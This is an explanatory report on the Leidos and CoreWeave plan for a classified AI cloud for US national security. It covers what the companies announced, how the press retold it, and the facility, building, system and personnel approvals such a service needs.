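# The Leidos and CoreWeave partnership on a secure AI cloud for US national security

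## Who are Leidos and CoreWeave, and what is a classified AI cloud?

On 30 July 2026 the government contractor Leidos and the AI cloud company CoreWeave announced that they would jointly offer dedicated AI computing to US intelligence agencies and the Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025. CoreWeave runs the kind of computing that modern AI needs but is new to government work. Leidos has worked for the military and the intelligence agencies for decades, but it sells services and systems rather than renting out computers. In their joint release, the companies said they plan to put CoreWeave's platform inside data centres accredited for the most closely guarded intelligence, while Leidos manages security, integration and customer relationships (CoreWeave, 2026).

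### CoreWeave and what it rents out

CoreWeave was founded in 2017 and, according to its chief executive, Michael Intrator, started in a New Jersey garage. It listed its shares on the Nasdaq in March 2025. The company rents out clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Its customers are mainly AI laboratories and large technology firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Most sign "take-or-pay" contracts lasting several years, under which they pay for a fixed amount of reserved capacity whether or not they use it.

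CoreWeave has grown very fast. Its *2025 Annual Report* lists 10 data centres drawing about 70 megawatts at the end of 2023, and 43 drawing more than 850 megawatts two years later. Annual revenue rose from $229 million to $5.1 billion over the same period, and *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) reports $3.66 billion for the latest quarter alone. But when CoreWeave filed to go public, two customers accounted for 77% of its revenue in the most recent year (Garfinkle, 2025). Relying on so few customers is one reason it might want the government as a client, even with more private demand than it can serve.

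What these customers rent is an AI cloud: computing built around GPUs, with the networking, storage and software needed to train and run AI models. It is easiest to see why all of those parts matter by following one model through its life. Suppose an intelligence agency wants a language model that can summarise field reports. (The example is invented, but the steps are the usual ones.)

The first step is training. The model starts as billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, set more or less at random. Software feeds it a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual one, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. The job is too big for one chip, so it is split among thousands of GPUs, which must constantly combine their corrections before continuing. One slow connection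 or failing machine can hold up all the others.

GPUs are only part of what an AI cloud company sells. CoreWeave says its cloud also includes network equipment that carries 800 gigabits per second, storage software that keeps copies of data on the GPU machines themselves, and a control system called Mission Control that looks for early signs of failure so operators can replace a machine before it stalls a job. CoreWeave leaves out the hypervisor, the software that ordinary clouds use to divide one machine among several customers, because it reduces performance. It relies instead on separate processors to keep customers' work separate.

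The next step is fine-tuning. Our agency would probably start with a trained model rather than train one from scratch. It would continue the training on a much smaller set of examples, say twenty thousand old reports paired with the summaries its analysts wrote. The weights shift a little and the model picks up the agency's vocabulary and house style. This takes far less computing than the original training, but it is when secrets enter the model. Language models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so the agency would have to guard the fine-tuned weights about as carefully as the reports.

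The last step is inference, which means using the finished model, whose weights now stay fixed. An analyst attaches a report and types a question, and the GPUs run the text through the weights to produce an answer a word or so at a time. A single query takes little computing power, but thousands of analysts may be asking questions all day and want quick answers. CoreWeave runs some of this work at smaller sites close to its customers and puts heavy training in larger ones, because a short delay matters less for training. The questions need protection too, since a list of them would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service even without the answers.

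### Leidos and the work of an integrator

Leidos is a much older and larger company than CoreWeave. The physicist Robert Beyster founded it in 1969, and it is based in Reston, Virginia. In the July release, the companies put its workforce at more than 50,000 and its revenue at about $17.2 billion for the year to 2 January 2026. Leidos' *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator, gives an earlier count of 47,000 employees at the end of that year.

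According to the filing, Leidos also earned 87% of its revenue from US government contracts, and 53% of its employees held security clearances. That is roughly 25,000 cleared people, more than ten times CoreWeave's total staff of 2,189 at about the same date. Clearances take time, and the government grants them only to people who need them for a job, so a cloud company cannot hire such a workforce in a quarter or two.

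Leidos is a systems integrator, a contractor that combines other firms' products into a working system for a government customer. GPUs alone would not give an agency's analysts anything they could use. Someone has to connect the machines to the agency's databases, convert the reports stored there into a form a model can read, and make sure each analyst sees only what they have permission to see. Someone also has to prepare evidence for security officials, watch the network for intruders, and provide support when it breaks. The July plan assigns these tasks to Leidos under the headings of mission integration, accreditation support, cyber operations, data engineering and customer delivery. CoreWeave handles the infrastructure, networking, storage and the software that schedules work across the machines.

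Leidos's other recent work gives a fair idea of what this looks like. In February, Leidos (2026) announced a $142 million award to modernise computing for the Compartmented Enterprise Services Office, part of the agency that runs the Department of War's networks. The award covers engineering, software development, operations and cybersecurity for web applications that the department and the intelligence agencies use to share information. This is probably the work most similar to the CoreWeave plan. ASDNews' *Leidos to Modernize and Secure USAF Cloud Operations* (2026) describes Leidos's work on Cloud One, a programme that helps Air Force units move their applications to the cloud. In January, Leidos also agreed to build OpenAI's models into the everyday work of its government customers, according to Cheng's *Leidos, OpenAI Partner To Deploy AI Across Federal Agencies* (2026).

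In both the OpenAI and CoreWeave arrangements, another company supplies the technology and Leidos adapts it for the agency. This suits Leidos's finances. It spent $187 million of its own money on research and development in its 2025 fiscal year, about 1.1% of revenue, which is less than a company would spend if it planned to build its own AI cloud. Leidos tells investors that it often teams with other companies to bid for large contracts, sometimes as the lead contractor and sometimes as a subcontractor, and that it bids against those same companies at other times. So a partnership with CoreWeave need not be exclusive.

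### Classified information and the rooms that hold it

The United States sorts its national security secrets by how much harm their release could do. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, officials mark information Confidential if they could reasonably expect its disclosure to cause damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". To read a classified document, a person must have a clearance at the document's level or above and need the information for their work.

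Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is information that comes from intelligence sources and methods, or would reveal them, and is therefore subject to extra access controls. It is often mistaken for a fourth classification level above Top Secret. For example, a transcript of a foreign official's phone call reveals that someone was listening, even though the conversation itself may be unimportant. Officials divide SCI into compartments. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance can open a compartment only after officials have approved the analyst both for SCI and for that compartment.

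Other kinds of information have their own access rules, which apply to computers as well as people. Information about the design of nuclear weapons, for instance, is "Restricted Data" under a separate law. In June 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, announced a cloud built with Amazon Web Services (AWS) that was the first to receive enterprise-wide authorization for Secret Restricted Data (NNSA, 2026). *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026) reported that AWS launched another cloud the same day, for private companies that handle classified work at the Secret level. Knowing that a document is Secret is therefore not enough to know which cloud may hold it. The phrase "classified AI cloud" covers a range of possible systems, and one that can take Secret files may be useless to an analyst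 working with SCI.

Agencies store and work on SCI in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF, pronounced "skiff"), a room or building that the government has accredited for the purpose. Its walls, doors, locks and alarms must meet a common standard, guards or access systems control who enters, and visitors leave their phones outside. Many SCIFs are offices or conference rooms. CoreWeave plans a larger SCIF, a data centre with the electricity and cooling that racks of GPUs require.

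An ordinary cloud region is a group of data centres in one area that a provider runs as a single pool. Agencies can't send SCI to one because nearly everything that makes it convenient also makes it unsuitable for classified data. The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026) describes a commercial AI cloud as close to the reverse of what secrecy demands, with large shared sites, capacity that expands and contracts, and customers who log in over the open internet. Classified work needs hardware in a facility cleared for the data, cleared staff to run it, and no connection to the public internet.

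CoreWeave says its backbone network joins data centres in North America and Europe and connects directly to the major telecoms carriers. It also says that about a tenth of its employees work outside the United States, that its existing data centres are in leased buildings, and that in some of them the landlord controls the generators and fuel tanks. An AI laboratory need not worry about any of this, but an official responsible for SCI would have to ask about every item.

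Encryption does not solve this problem. It protects data in transit and in storage, but a GPU generally has to work on decrypted data, which whoever controls the machine at that moment may be able to read. Some newer chips can shield data during computation, which helps, but a SCIF is still needed to control who can enter the building and who has administrator rights.

The Next Web concludes that clearance, not chips, is scarce in this deal. That is a reporter's inference, but a reasonable one, because CoreWeave already had more than a gigawatt of power in use early in 2026 and any classified installation would be tiny by comparison.

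### What "sovereign" means in this deal

Leidos and CoreWeave describe their planned service as "sovereign", a word that elsewhere usually reflects a worry about foreign control. For example, a European ministry might rent servers in Frankfurt from an American company. The ministry's data is stored in Europe, but under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities can require the company to produce data it holds abroad. Depending on the ministry's concern, a sovereign cloud could mean one located in the country, owned by a domestic company, or beyond the reach of foreign courts. A service can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others.

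An American agency that rents from two American companies has much less reason to worry about any of these risks, so the word must mean something else here. CoreWeave and Leidos do not define it, but they pair it with "dedicated" and describe capacity "dedicated to U.S. government workloads". It seems to mean computing reserved for the US government, which commercial customers cannot use.

That promise does not guarantee that the government would own the machines or the models that run on them, or that it could carry on without CoreWeave if the two fell out. An agency that wanted those guarantees would need to get them written into a contract.

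### CoreWeave Federal

CoreWeave's move towards government began nine months before the Leidos announcement. On 28 October 2025, CoreWeave (2025) said it intended to expand into the federal market through a new business, CoreWeave Federal, meant to serve government agencies and the Defense Industrial Base (the companies that supply the military). CoreWeave timed the news for a Washington conference run by Nvidia, the chipmaker whose GPUs it rents out.

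The announcement mostly described preparations. CoreWeave had expanded its office on Pennsylvania Avenue and appointed people to lead security, legal matters and government affairs. It was still planning to make its platform comply with FedRAMP, the government's programme for assessing cloud services that handle unclassified federal data. It was therefore some way from being ready to host SCI.

As evidence of its experience with public bodies, CoreWeave cited Weights & Biases, a software company it had bought earlier in 2025. Developers use Weights & Biases tools to record the data, settings and results of each training run, so that they can compare runs and repeat the good ones. The company's newer products handle fine-tuning, inference and the monitoring of finished models. Such records are useful to agencies, particularly if someone later asks how a model came to give a bad answer. Still,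 selling software that tracks experiments is a much smaller job than holding an agency's data and running its models, and the October release did not name the agencies concerned.

CoreWeave named a customer soon afterwards. On its earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Intrator described CoreWeave Federal as "recently launched" and said NASA was already using the company's services at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (CoreWeave, 2025). He did not specify which services or how much NASA was spending. The laboratory mainly does civilian space science, so I would not put much weight on this example as preparation for SCI, but it suggests that a federal institution could buy from CoreWeave before the Leidos partnership.

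It is unclear how far the business has progressed since then. In the July 2026 release, the two companies again referred to its "recent launch", but in early December 2026 CoreWeave still said on its CoreWeave Federal web page that it "plans to enter the federal market". The page may be out of date, since CoreWeave used the same sentence in October 2025. CoreWeave also still describes alignment with FedRAMP there as work in progress.

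## What did the companies announce in July 2026, and what have they committed to?

In a joint release on 30 July 2026, Leidos and CoreWeave announced a plan to sell a secure AI cloud service for US national security. They did not say that anyone had agreed to buy it, and no buyer was publicly known by early December. Most of what outsiders know about the deal comes from that short release and from what CoreWeave's chief executive, Intrator, told investors twelve days after its publication.

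### What they plan to offer

Each company's role would be similar to its existing work. CoreWeave would supply the computing platform, and Leidos would adapt it to agencies' needs, help secure it and deliver it to customers.

That last task probably matters most commercially. It suggests that agencies would deal with Leidos and that CoreWeave would be its supplier, but the companies did not say which of them would sign a contract with the government.

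CoreWeave and Leidos listed five "features envisioned":

- **Classified AI cloud services:** secure environments where agencies could train, fine-tune, test, run and monitor models.
- **Intelligence analyst augmentation:** AI tools that combine reports from several sources, examine imagery and support decisions.
- **Cyber AI ranges:** simulated networks for rehearsing attacks and defences, and for testing how AI systems hold up against an adversary.
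- **Synthetic data and simulation:** artificial data and "digital twins" (software replicas of real equipment or places) for training and planning.
- **Edge-to-cloud AI orchestration:** links between the central cloud and units in the field, including those that work without a connection.

Only the first of these is close to what CoreWeave sells today. The other four are mostly applications that someone would have to build or buy and run on the cloud. The companies did not say who would build them, and did not name an existing product for any of the five.

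Leidos has two recent projects it might contribute, though this is only a guess because the July release mentions neither. ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos, CoreWeave Partner on Secure AI for National Security Missions* (2026) reports that Leidos had recently introduced Parcata, a platform that finds and fixes software vulnerabilities without human intervention, and that in June it had teamed up with The Modern Data Company to help agencies connect data held in separate systems. Parcata would fit the cyber ranges, where the companies want to rank vulnerabilities by urgency, and the data partnership would help with analysts' tools.

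### How firm the wording is

The companies use cautious language in the body of the release. They "intend" to bring AI cloud services to the Intelligence Community (the US agencies that collect and analyse intelligence) and the Department of War. CoreWeave "plans to offer" its platform, and the two companies "expect" to speed up the delivery of AI. They offer "potential solutions" for agencies whose AI systems are scattered and incompatible. Sachin Jain, CoreWeave's chief operating officer, is similarly quoted as saying "we intend to extend those capabilities".

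The announcement uses firmer language in the text under the headline and in an executive's quote, where a hurried reader is most likely to look. In the first, the companies described a collaboration "to deliver" AI capacity, with CoreWeave "to provide" the platform. In the second, Jason O'Connor, who runs Leidos's intelligence business, spoke of computing that was "ready for the realities of classified national security work" and added, "That is what our team will provide to our government partners." Taken alone, his words sound as if the product already exists.

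Leidos also "will lead" its share of the work, whereas CoreWeave "plans to offer" its own. The sentence describes which company would do which job but doesn't guarantee that there will be any work, so the Leidos wording isn't a stronger commitment.

In their July announcement, the companies wrote that the combined capabilities "will be designed" with federal security controls, audit records and data protection as basic requirements, so at least some of the design work still lay ahead. They also wrote that mission requirements and "federal appropriation priorities" would determine both how computing is deployed and its architecture, which means that what gets built depends on agency requests and congressional funding.

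This order is sensible because the companies need to know how many GPUs an agency needs and how sensitive its data is before they fill a secure building with them. But it means that the companies have not publicly promised to build anything ahead of demand. No agency has announced a take-or-pay commitment like those of CoreWeave's commercial customers, either.

### What they left out

The companies did not name a customer, put a value on the work, give a date by which any service would start or quote a government official. They wrote that secure AI capacity reserved for government work was "a top government priority", but cited no budget, strategy or agency request to support this. The NNSA itself announced the cloud that AWS built for nuclear weapons data, which is much better evidence that an agency wanted it.

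The companies also did not name a site. The phrase "SCIF-accredited data centers" describes where CoreWeave plans to offer its platform and does not establish that it already has such a facility. The building could belong to CoreWeave, Leidos, the government or a landlord, and it may not exist yet. Accreditation applies to a particular facility, so an outsider cannot check the project's progress without knowing which facility the companies have in mind.

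It is just as unclear who would own the machines. On CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) on 11 August, Intrator described CoreWeave Omni, a product for demand that "extends beyond our infrastructure", and said it had attracted interest from "sovereign" customers, among others. This suggests that CoreWeave is willing to sell its platform for use on computers it does not own. That might suit an agency that wanted to own its hardware, but Intrator did not connect Omni with the Leidos plan.

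The companies also did not say how many chips the service would use or what type. They said it would use the same technology as the most advanced AI deployments, adapted to the needs of classified work, but did not specify the GPU generation or how much they would have to change.

The missing quantity matters because CoreWeave has little spare capacity. Intrator told investors that near-term capacity was "effectively sold out", and Nitin Agrawal, the chief financial officer, said that several customers wanted each GPU the company brought online. Less than two weeks earlier, The Next Web had written that "the capacity is there to draw on". A classified cluster would probably use newly bought machines, but CoreWeave could rent those to other customers, and it has not said that it will set any aside.

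The companies did not say whether the deal is exclusive. Given how Leidos usually works with partners, it is unlikely to have given up the right to work with other cloud companies without getting something in return. CoreWeave could presumably look for other integrators too.

These gaps are not suspicious in themselves, because contractors commonly form a team before there is a contract to bid for. But the July release gives no customer, price or duration, whereas Leidos's October 2026 announcement of an award from US Cyber Command gave all three. Leidos said the command had selected it to support cyber operations. EconoTimes' *Leidos Says It Received a $160 Million U.S. Cyber Command Award* (2026) gives the term as five years and lists work including operational planning, threat assessment and cyber defence.

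### The agreements still to be signed

On the day of the announcement, The Next Web reported that the arrangement depended, according to a CoreWeave filing, on definitive agreements the companies had not yet signed. By this account, the companies had announced only an outline of the deal, and its terms would not be fixed until they signed these binding contracts.

The claim about definitive agreements comes from a single news report in The Next Web, which did not give the filing's date or type. A general web search on 6 December 2026 did not find the filing, and the copy of the release on CoreWeave's website does not mention definitive agreements.

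The mismatch may have arisen because The Next Web's reporter read a version of the release that included a paragraph of legal cautions. Listed companies often attach one to announcements about their plans, but the website copy has none. The Next Web followed its remark about the filing with a quotation about "mission requirements and federal appropriation priorities", which appears word for word in the release. Even if this guess is wrong, the outlet's claim about the filing is easy to believe because it fits the cautious verbs and the missing terms.

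It is also unclear which agreements The Next Web meant, because the project needs at least two. Leidos and CoreWeave need a contract with each other, which would normally settle who buys the GPUs, who bears the loss if accreditation comes late, how they divide the revenue, and whether either may work with a competitor. One or both of them also need a contract with an agency. Signing the first contract would not give them a customer, but they would find it hard to fulfil an agency's order until they had signed it.

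### How the press retold it

Several outlets covered the announcement, but not always with the companies' caution. ExecutiveBiz, a trade publication for government contractors, wrote that the offering "will include" features the companies had "envisioned", and that CoreWeave "will provide" a platform it "plans to offer". The article also advertised a September conference that Leidos was backing, so its publisher had a conflict of interest.

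Intelligence Community News' *Leidos and CoreWeave collaborate* reprints the announcement nearly word for word, so it keeps "intend", "plans" and "expect". But it leaves out the list of features and the sentence on appropriations. Its readers would know that the companies were only planning, but not that the plan depended on federal money.

The news service Benzinga described the features more carefully, as "planned capabilities", in *CoreWeave Trending After Partnering With Leidos* (2026). The table compares the release's wording with that of the four accounts.

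| Account | The five features | CoreWeave's platform | Dependence on federal funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint release (CoreWeave) | "envisioned" | "plans to offer" | Included |
| ExecutiveBiz | "will include" | "will provide" | Left out |
| Intelligence Community News | Left out | "plans to offer" | Left out |
| Benzinga | "planned" | "plans to offer" | Left out |
| The Next Web | "intend to offer" | "will place" | Included |

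The Next Web opened by saying that CoreWeave "will place" its platform inside SCIFs, which is a firmer claim than the companies had made. But it was also the only one of the four outlets to ask what anyone had signed, and it answered "Not much yet."

The companies wrote that Leidos would lead "secure architecture accreditation support". Benzinga dropped the word "support", and The Next Web listed accreditation among the tasks that Leidos would handle. Both versions could mislead readers about Leidos's role. Leidos can prepare the evidence and guide CoreWeave through the process, but the government decides whether to accredit a facility.

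Benzinga also reported that CoreWeave's shares were up 6.93%, at $79.02, when it published its article on Friday 31 July. This rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the deal, because the release had come out before trading began on Thursday and they had already had a full day to react. Some of Friday's rise may have been a delayed response, but Benzinga gave no evidence that separates the effect of the Leidos news from other influences on a volatile stock.

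### From August to December 2026

Intrator discussed the partnership in two sentences of his prepared remarks on the August call. He said the collaboration "marks an important step in the growth of CoreWeave Federal" and the companies were working together to deliver secure AI faster for defence, national security and intelligence. He did not add a customer, site or date to the July announcement.

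He described other business in definite terms that he did not use for Leidos. He introduced the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs as a new customer. He said that with the equipment maker Caterpillar, "we will deploy" Nvidia's Vera Rubin system. He also said that the company had signed its first CoreWeave Omni deal in the past few weeks and that Omni would begin to scale in 2027. If he had a signed government order, he would have had every reason to mention it alongside these, unless secrecy prevented him.

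In the same remarks, Intrator listed "national security missions" among the places where AI was becoming embedded, then said that CoreWeave saw this breadth in its backlog and its new commitments. Revenue backlog is the revenue a company expects from signed contracts but has not yet earned, so CoreWeave may already have had some national security contracts. However, the list also covered software, industry and finance, and he did not break the total down. The $104 billion backlog he reported was the figure for the end of June, a month before the Leidos announcement. He also mentioned more than $25 billion in commitments since then, but did not link any of it to Leidos.

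CoreWeave next reported results on 10 November. Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*, reported that the company had raised its full-year forecast. Intrator's statement, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave hits double-digit margins a quarter ahead of schedule* (2026), was about profit margins and revenue, which had grown by more than $1 billion in one quarter.

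A first classified contract could easily be too small to show up in numbers like these. Leidos's Cyber Command award averages $32 million a year, and CoreWeave took in about $40 million a day in the third quarter. We can therefore learn almost nothing from strong results about whether the partnership is making progress.

News searches on 6 December 2026 found no signed agreement between the companies, government award for the planned cloud or named site. This is weaker evidence that none exists than it would be for an ordinary commercial deal, because intelligence agencies do not publicise all their contracts and the companies may not be free to announce one. CoreWeave also said at the start of the August call that it was under no obligation to update its forward-looking statements. The plan could have advanced, stalled or changed since the summer without either company announcing it.

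## What approvals does an AI cloud need before it can hold classified data?

Before an agency could put classified data on the cloud that Leidos and CoreWeave are planning, government officials would have to approve the companies, the building, the computer system and the staff. These four approvals are separate decisions under different rules, usually made by different officials. They are easy to confuse because the vocabulary overlaps. The companies' phrase "SCIF-accredited data centers", for example, refers only to the building. FedRAMP, the only approval CoreWeave names on its federal web page, is not one of the four because it covers unclassified data.

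### The company

A company needs a facility clearance to do classified work. The clearance means the government has decided that it can trust the company with secrets up to a certain level. Despite its name, it is a judgement about the business, not its premises. In *Imperatives for Meeting Risk Management and Efficiencies Goals for Industry Classified Facilities*, Spangler and Adler name 32 CFR Part 117 as the overall guidance. This federal regulation sets the rules of the National Industrial Security Program, through which the government shares classified information with contractors.

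To get a clearance, a company needs a sponsor, either an agency or a contractor that already has a clearance. The sponsor must show that the company needs classified information for actual work. Leidos could sponsor CoreWeave if it brought CoreWeave into a classified contract as a subcontractor. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles most of these cases, then examines the company's ownership, structure and record. The company's most senior manager and the people in charge of its security also need personal clearances at the same level as the company's.

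Much of the review concerns foreign ownership, control or influence. Officials ask whether a foreign investor, lender or customer could steer the company in a way that exposes secrets, even if it has never tried to. The company lists its foreign shareholders, directors, debts, contracts and income on a standard form. If officials find a problem, remedies range from a board resolution to a proxy agreement, under which cleared American citizens run the business and the foreign owner keeps little more than a financial interest.

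This review is more than a formality for a listed company that borrows heavily and runs data centres in Europe, though nothing public suggests that CoreWeave would fail it. CoreWeave could put the classified work in a subsidiary with its own clearance, but the parent would then have to get a clearance too or formally exclude itself from access to the classified information. CoreWeave does not say on its website whether CoreWeave Federal is a separate legal entity.

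A company that works in another company's SCIF still needs its own facility clearance to work on a classified contract, even as a subcontractor. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) makes this point about the Secure Space Network, which the Department of War launched in September 2026 to give more companies access to accredited workspaces. So CoreWeave could not rely on Leidos's clearance if its own engineers ran the machines. It might manage without one if it only supplied equipment and software for Leidos's staff to run, but it would then have to train them on its platform.

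### The building

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the Intelligence Community, sets the rules for SCIFs. Its Intelligence Community Directive 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), allows people to store, process or discuss SCI only in a SCIF that an official has already accredited. The head of an intelligence agency can accredit a SCIF or delegate that decision to one named accrediting official. If a building cannot meet the standard, someone other than the official who requests a waiver must decide whether to grant it.

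A companion standard, ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), requires an accrediting official to sponsor the project from the planning stage. That official must approve the concept, the construction security plan and the final design before work starts. Leidos and CoreWeave therefore cannot build a SCIF first and look for a customer afterwards. They need either an agency that wants the building or space in an existing SCIF.

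American companies must design and build the SCIF using US citizens, permanent residents or certain others with legal protection, such as refugees, unless the official agrees on safeguards for using anyone else. The walls, floor and ceiling must resist break-ins and show damage if someone gets through, including above false ceilings and below raised floors. The requirement for raised floors matters in data centres, which often run cables and cold air beneath them.

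Staff can enter through an automated system that checks at least two things, such as a badge and a fingerprint. Under the standard, however, this system cannot serve as the lock on an empty SCIF, and an alarm must detect anyone who enters without permission.

ODNI also requires protection against two kinds of eavesdropping. If people will discuss SCI in the room, its walls must keep conversations from carrying outside. Computers and cables also give off faint signals that someone nearby might be able to record and turn back into data. The government calls protection against this TEMPEST. A certified specialist reviews the plans and recommends whether the room needs shielding, which costs much more to add after construction. According to the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024), this specialist is a government employee and has the final say on TEMPEST measures. The specialist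 would have far more equipment and cabling to consider in a hall full of GPU racks than in an office.

ODNI's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2016) describes the last steps. The accrediting official or a deputy inspects the site and reviews its documents, including a detailed facility checklist, operating procedures and emergency plans. The official can also order a search for hidden listening devices. If the site passes, the official issues a letter of accreditation recording the SCIF's type and any waivers. The agency must re-evaluate the SCIF at least every five years and reaccredit it after a major modification or a change in the threat or the sensitivity of the work.

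### The computer system

The building and the computer system need separate approvals, so a system in an accredited building can still lack approval for classified work. Microsoft, for instance, lists two approvals for its Top Secret cloud, one for the system under Directive 503 and one for its facilities under Directive 705.

The current Directive 503, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, replaced a version from 2015. It defines an authorization as a decision to accept a defined level of risk from running a particular system, at a particular classification level, in a specific environment. The person who makes it is the authorizing official, who must be a government employee and is normally the agency's chief information officer. (Officials abbreviate both "authorizing official" and the building's "accrediting official" to AO, which does not help.)

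The work before that decision follows a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Microsoft's *Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 503*, which describes the older version, explains that the directive lets intelligence agencies use standards from NIST and from the Committee on National Security Systems. Two documents do most of the work:

- NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than a thousand security and privacy controls. A control can be technical, such as recording who opened a file, or physical, such as guarding a door.
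- CNSSI 1253 is the committee's instruction for choosing among those controls. Staff rate the harm that would follow if the system leaked data, if someone altered the data, and if the system stopped working. They rate each as low, moderate or high, and the three ratings give them a starting set of controls.

For the first section's model that summarises field reports, staff would rate confidentiality high because a leak could expose an intelligence source. They might rate availability only moderate if analysts could go back to reading the full reports during an outage. The engineers would then have to do more to restrict access than to keep the service running through power cuts. Staff can add or remove controls to suit the system, but they have to justify the changes.

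Engineers then put the controls in place and document them, and an assessor tests whether they work. The authorizing official appoints the assessor but is not allowed to act as the assessor. After receiving the results, the official can authorize the system, authorize it with conditions or refuse, and must give reasons.

Approval is a matter of judgement. ODNI tells officials to weigh security against the mission, cost, schedule and civil liberties, among other things, so two agencies could reach different decisions about the same cluster. An official can delegate decisions about less sensitive systems, but not about systems where a breach would have a severe or catastrophic effect. Those would almost certainly include a large store of SCI.

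The approval is also narrow, because officials must evaluate a system separately on Top Secret, Secret and unclassified networks, and in each environment where it runs. Leidos and CoreWeave might therefore need several authorizations to sell one cluster design widely. If the Intelligence Community adopted their cloud as an official shared service, the community's chief information officer would make the authorization decision or choose who did.

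### The staff

Everyone who can read the data or who controls the machines needs a clearance, approval for SCI and approval for each relevant compartment. ODNI sets the standards in Directive 704, *Personnel Security Standards and Procedures Governing Eligibility for Access*.

Typically, the employee fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, finances and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers and interview people who know the applicant. A government official decides whether the person is eligible, and the agency briefs the employee on the compartments they need for their job. A company generally cannot start this for its employees until officials are at least processing its own facility clearance, so delays in that clearance also delay those of its staff.

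Leidos's roughly 25,000 cleared employees are an advantage, though few of them are likely to know how to repair a CoreWeave cluster. CoreWeave's engineers know how, but an agency could not give them access to a live system until they had the same clearances.

### Where FedRAMP and the impact levels fit

FedRAMP excludes classified data and national security systems, so passing it does not approve a service for classified work. AWS's GovCloud had 83 FedRAMP authorizations in May 2026, but the NNSA environment for nuclear weapons data, also built with AWS, needed its own authorization.

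In 2026, FedRAMP began issuing a "certification" instead of an "authorization", partly to avoid confusion with an agency's authorization to operate, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). It also replaced its Low, Moderate and High levels with four classes, A to D.

A provider can earn a class in two ways. The older route, Rev5, relies mainly on written documents that describe the service's security at one point in time. Under the newer one, 20x, the provider must keep showing that its service is secure through measurable results. Will (2026) counted the 20x certifications in early November in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*. The table sets Will's counts beside FedRAMP's list of the old levels and its guidance on what each class is suited to.

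| Class | Closest old level | Usually adequate for | 20x certifications, 3 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ready (a preliminary status) | Pilots, testing and uses with negligible risk | 7 |
| B | Low | Most low-impact systems | 12, all from the pilot phase |
| C | Moderate | Most low- and moderate-impact systems | 1 full, about 14 from the pilot phase |
| D | High | Most systems at any impact level | None |

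The classes only roughly match the old levels. FedRAMP stresses that a class measures how much evidence a provider supplies about its security, not how secure the service is. An agency must still rate its own system as low, moderate or high impact and decide whether the service suits it.

There is also good reason not to treat the evidence as proof. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reported that FedRAMP approved a major Microsoft cloud product even though its reviewers could not vouch for the product's security. Microsoft had not fully explained how it protected sensitive data moving between servers. That was one product under the old rules, but it shows that a service can win approval with important questions unanswered.

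The Department of War's "impact levels" are a separate scale, despite the similar name. Level 2 is for public and other low-risk data, and levels 4 and 5 are for increasingly sensitive unclassified data. Level 6 covers classified data up to Secret, and no level covers Top Secret or SCI. The department assesses a cloud service against a level, and an office that wants to use the service must then authorize its own system. To serve both of the markets they named, Leidos and CoreWeave may need level 6 for the military's Secret work and Directive 503 authorizations for SCI.

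Little carries over automatically from one approval to the next. In *Serving the most critical missions*, Evans, Lianza and Schaeufele announced that the internet company Cloudflare had reached Class D, the highest FedRAMP class, with NIST as its sponsoring agency. Cloudflare still had to pursue level 4 separately, and that level is for unclassified data.

The classified cloud does not strictly need FedRAMP authorization. CoreWeave still has reasons to want it, because agencies have plenty of unclassified AI work and the evidence gathered for it may be useful in later reviews. CoreWeave will probably have to take the slower Rev5 route, which FedRAMP recommends for providers that run their own data centres, as CoreWeave does, and for those seeking Class D. Class D also requires an agency sponsor, so CoreWeave would need an interested customer there as well.

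### Reusing approvals, and what Leidos can speed up

A new system can inherit security controls that are already in place, so its owners don't have to prove every control from scratch. For example, a computer system in a building with guards and approved locks can inherit those controls. Its owners point to the existing evidence, and the assessor concentrates on what is new. Similarly, once officials have approved a cluster's encryption and activity logs, a team that runs a summarising tool on the cluster can inherit both and has to show only that the tool itself is secure.

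Reusing an existing authorization can save a lot of work. In May 2026, FedRAMP's public product list showed one authorization and 28 reuses for a set of common controls for Oracle's government cloud, and 1,158 reuses for AWS GovCloud.

ODNI also tells intelligence agencies to accept one another's assessments as far as practical, and not to repeat tests unless their own authorizing official thinks it necessary. They can use assessments from elsewhere in government or from contractors if the standards are consistent. But they should test any differences in how the system is set up at the new site. An official who thinks another agency's decision creates an unacceptable risk refers the dispute to the Intelligence Community's chief information officer.

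A similar rule applies to buildings. Every intelligence agency must accept a SCIF that another agency has accredited without waivers. In practice, Spangler and Adler found "significant shortfalls" in how agencies share SCIFs. They were arguing for reform, but a contractor would be unwise to assume that a second agency will readily accept the first one's approval.

Leidos could save time by writing the construction security plan, supplying a security manager for the building site, preparing the documents for inspectors and assessors, and offering cleared staff. It might also offer an existing SCIF, though the companies have not said that it will. A Leidos subsidiary's product, IQ FedCloud, is on the FedRAMP list with five authorizations, so the group has been through at least the unclassified process.

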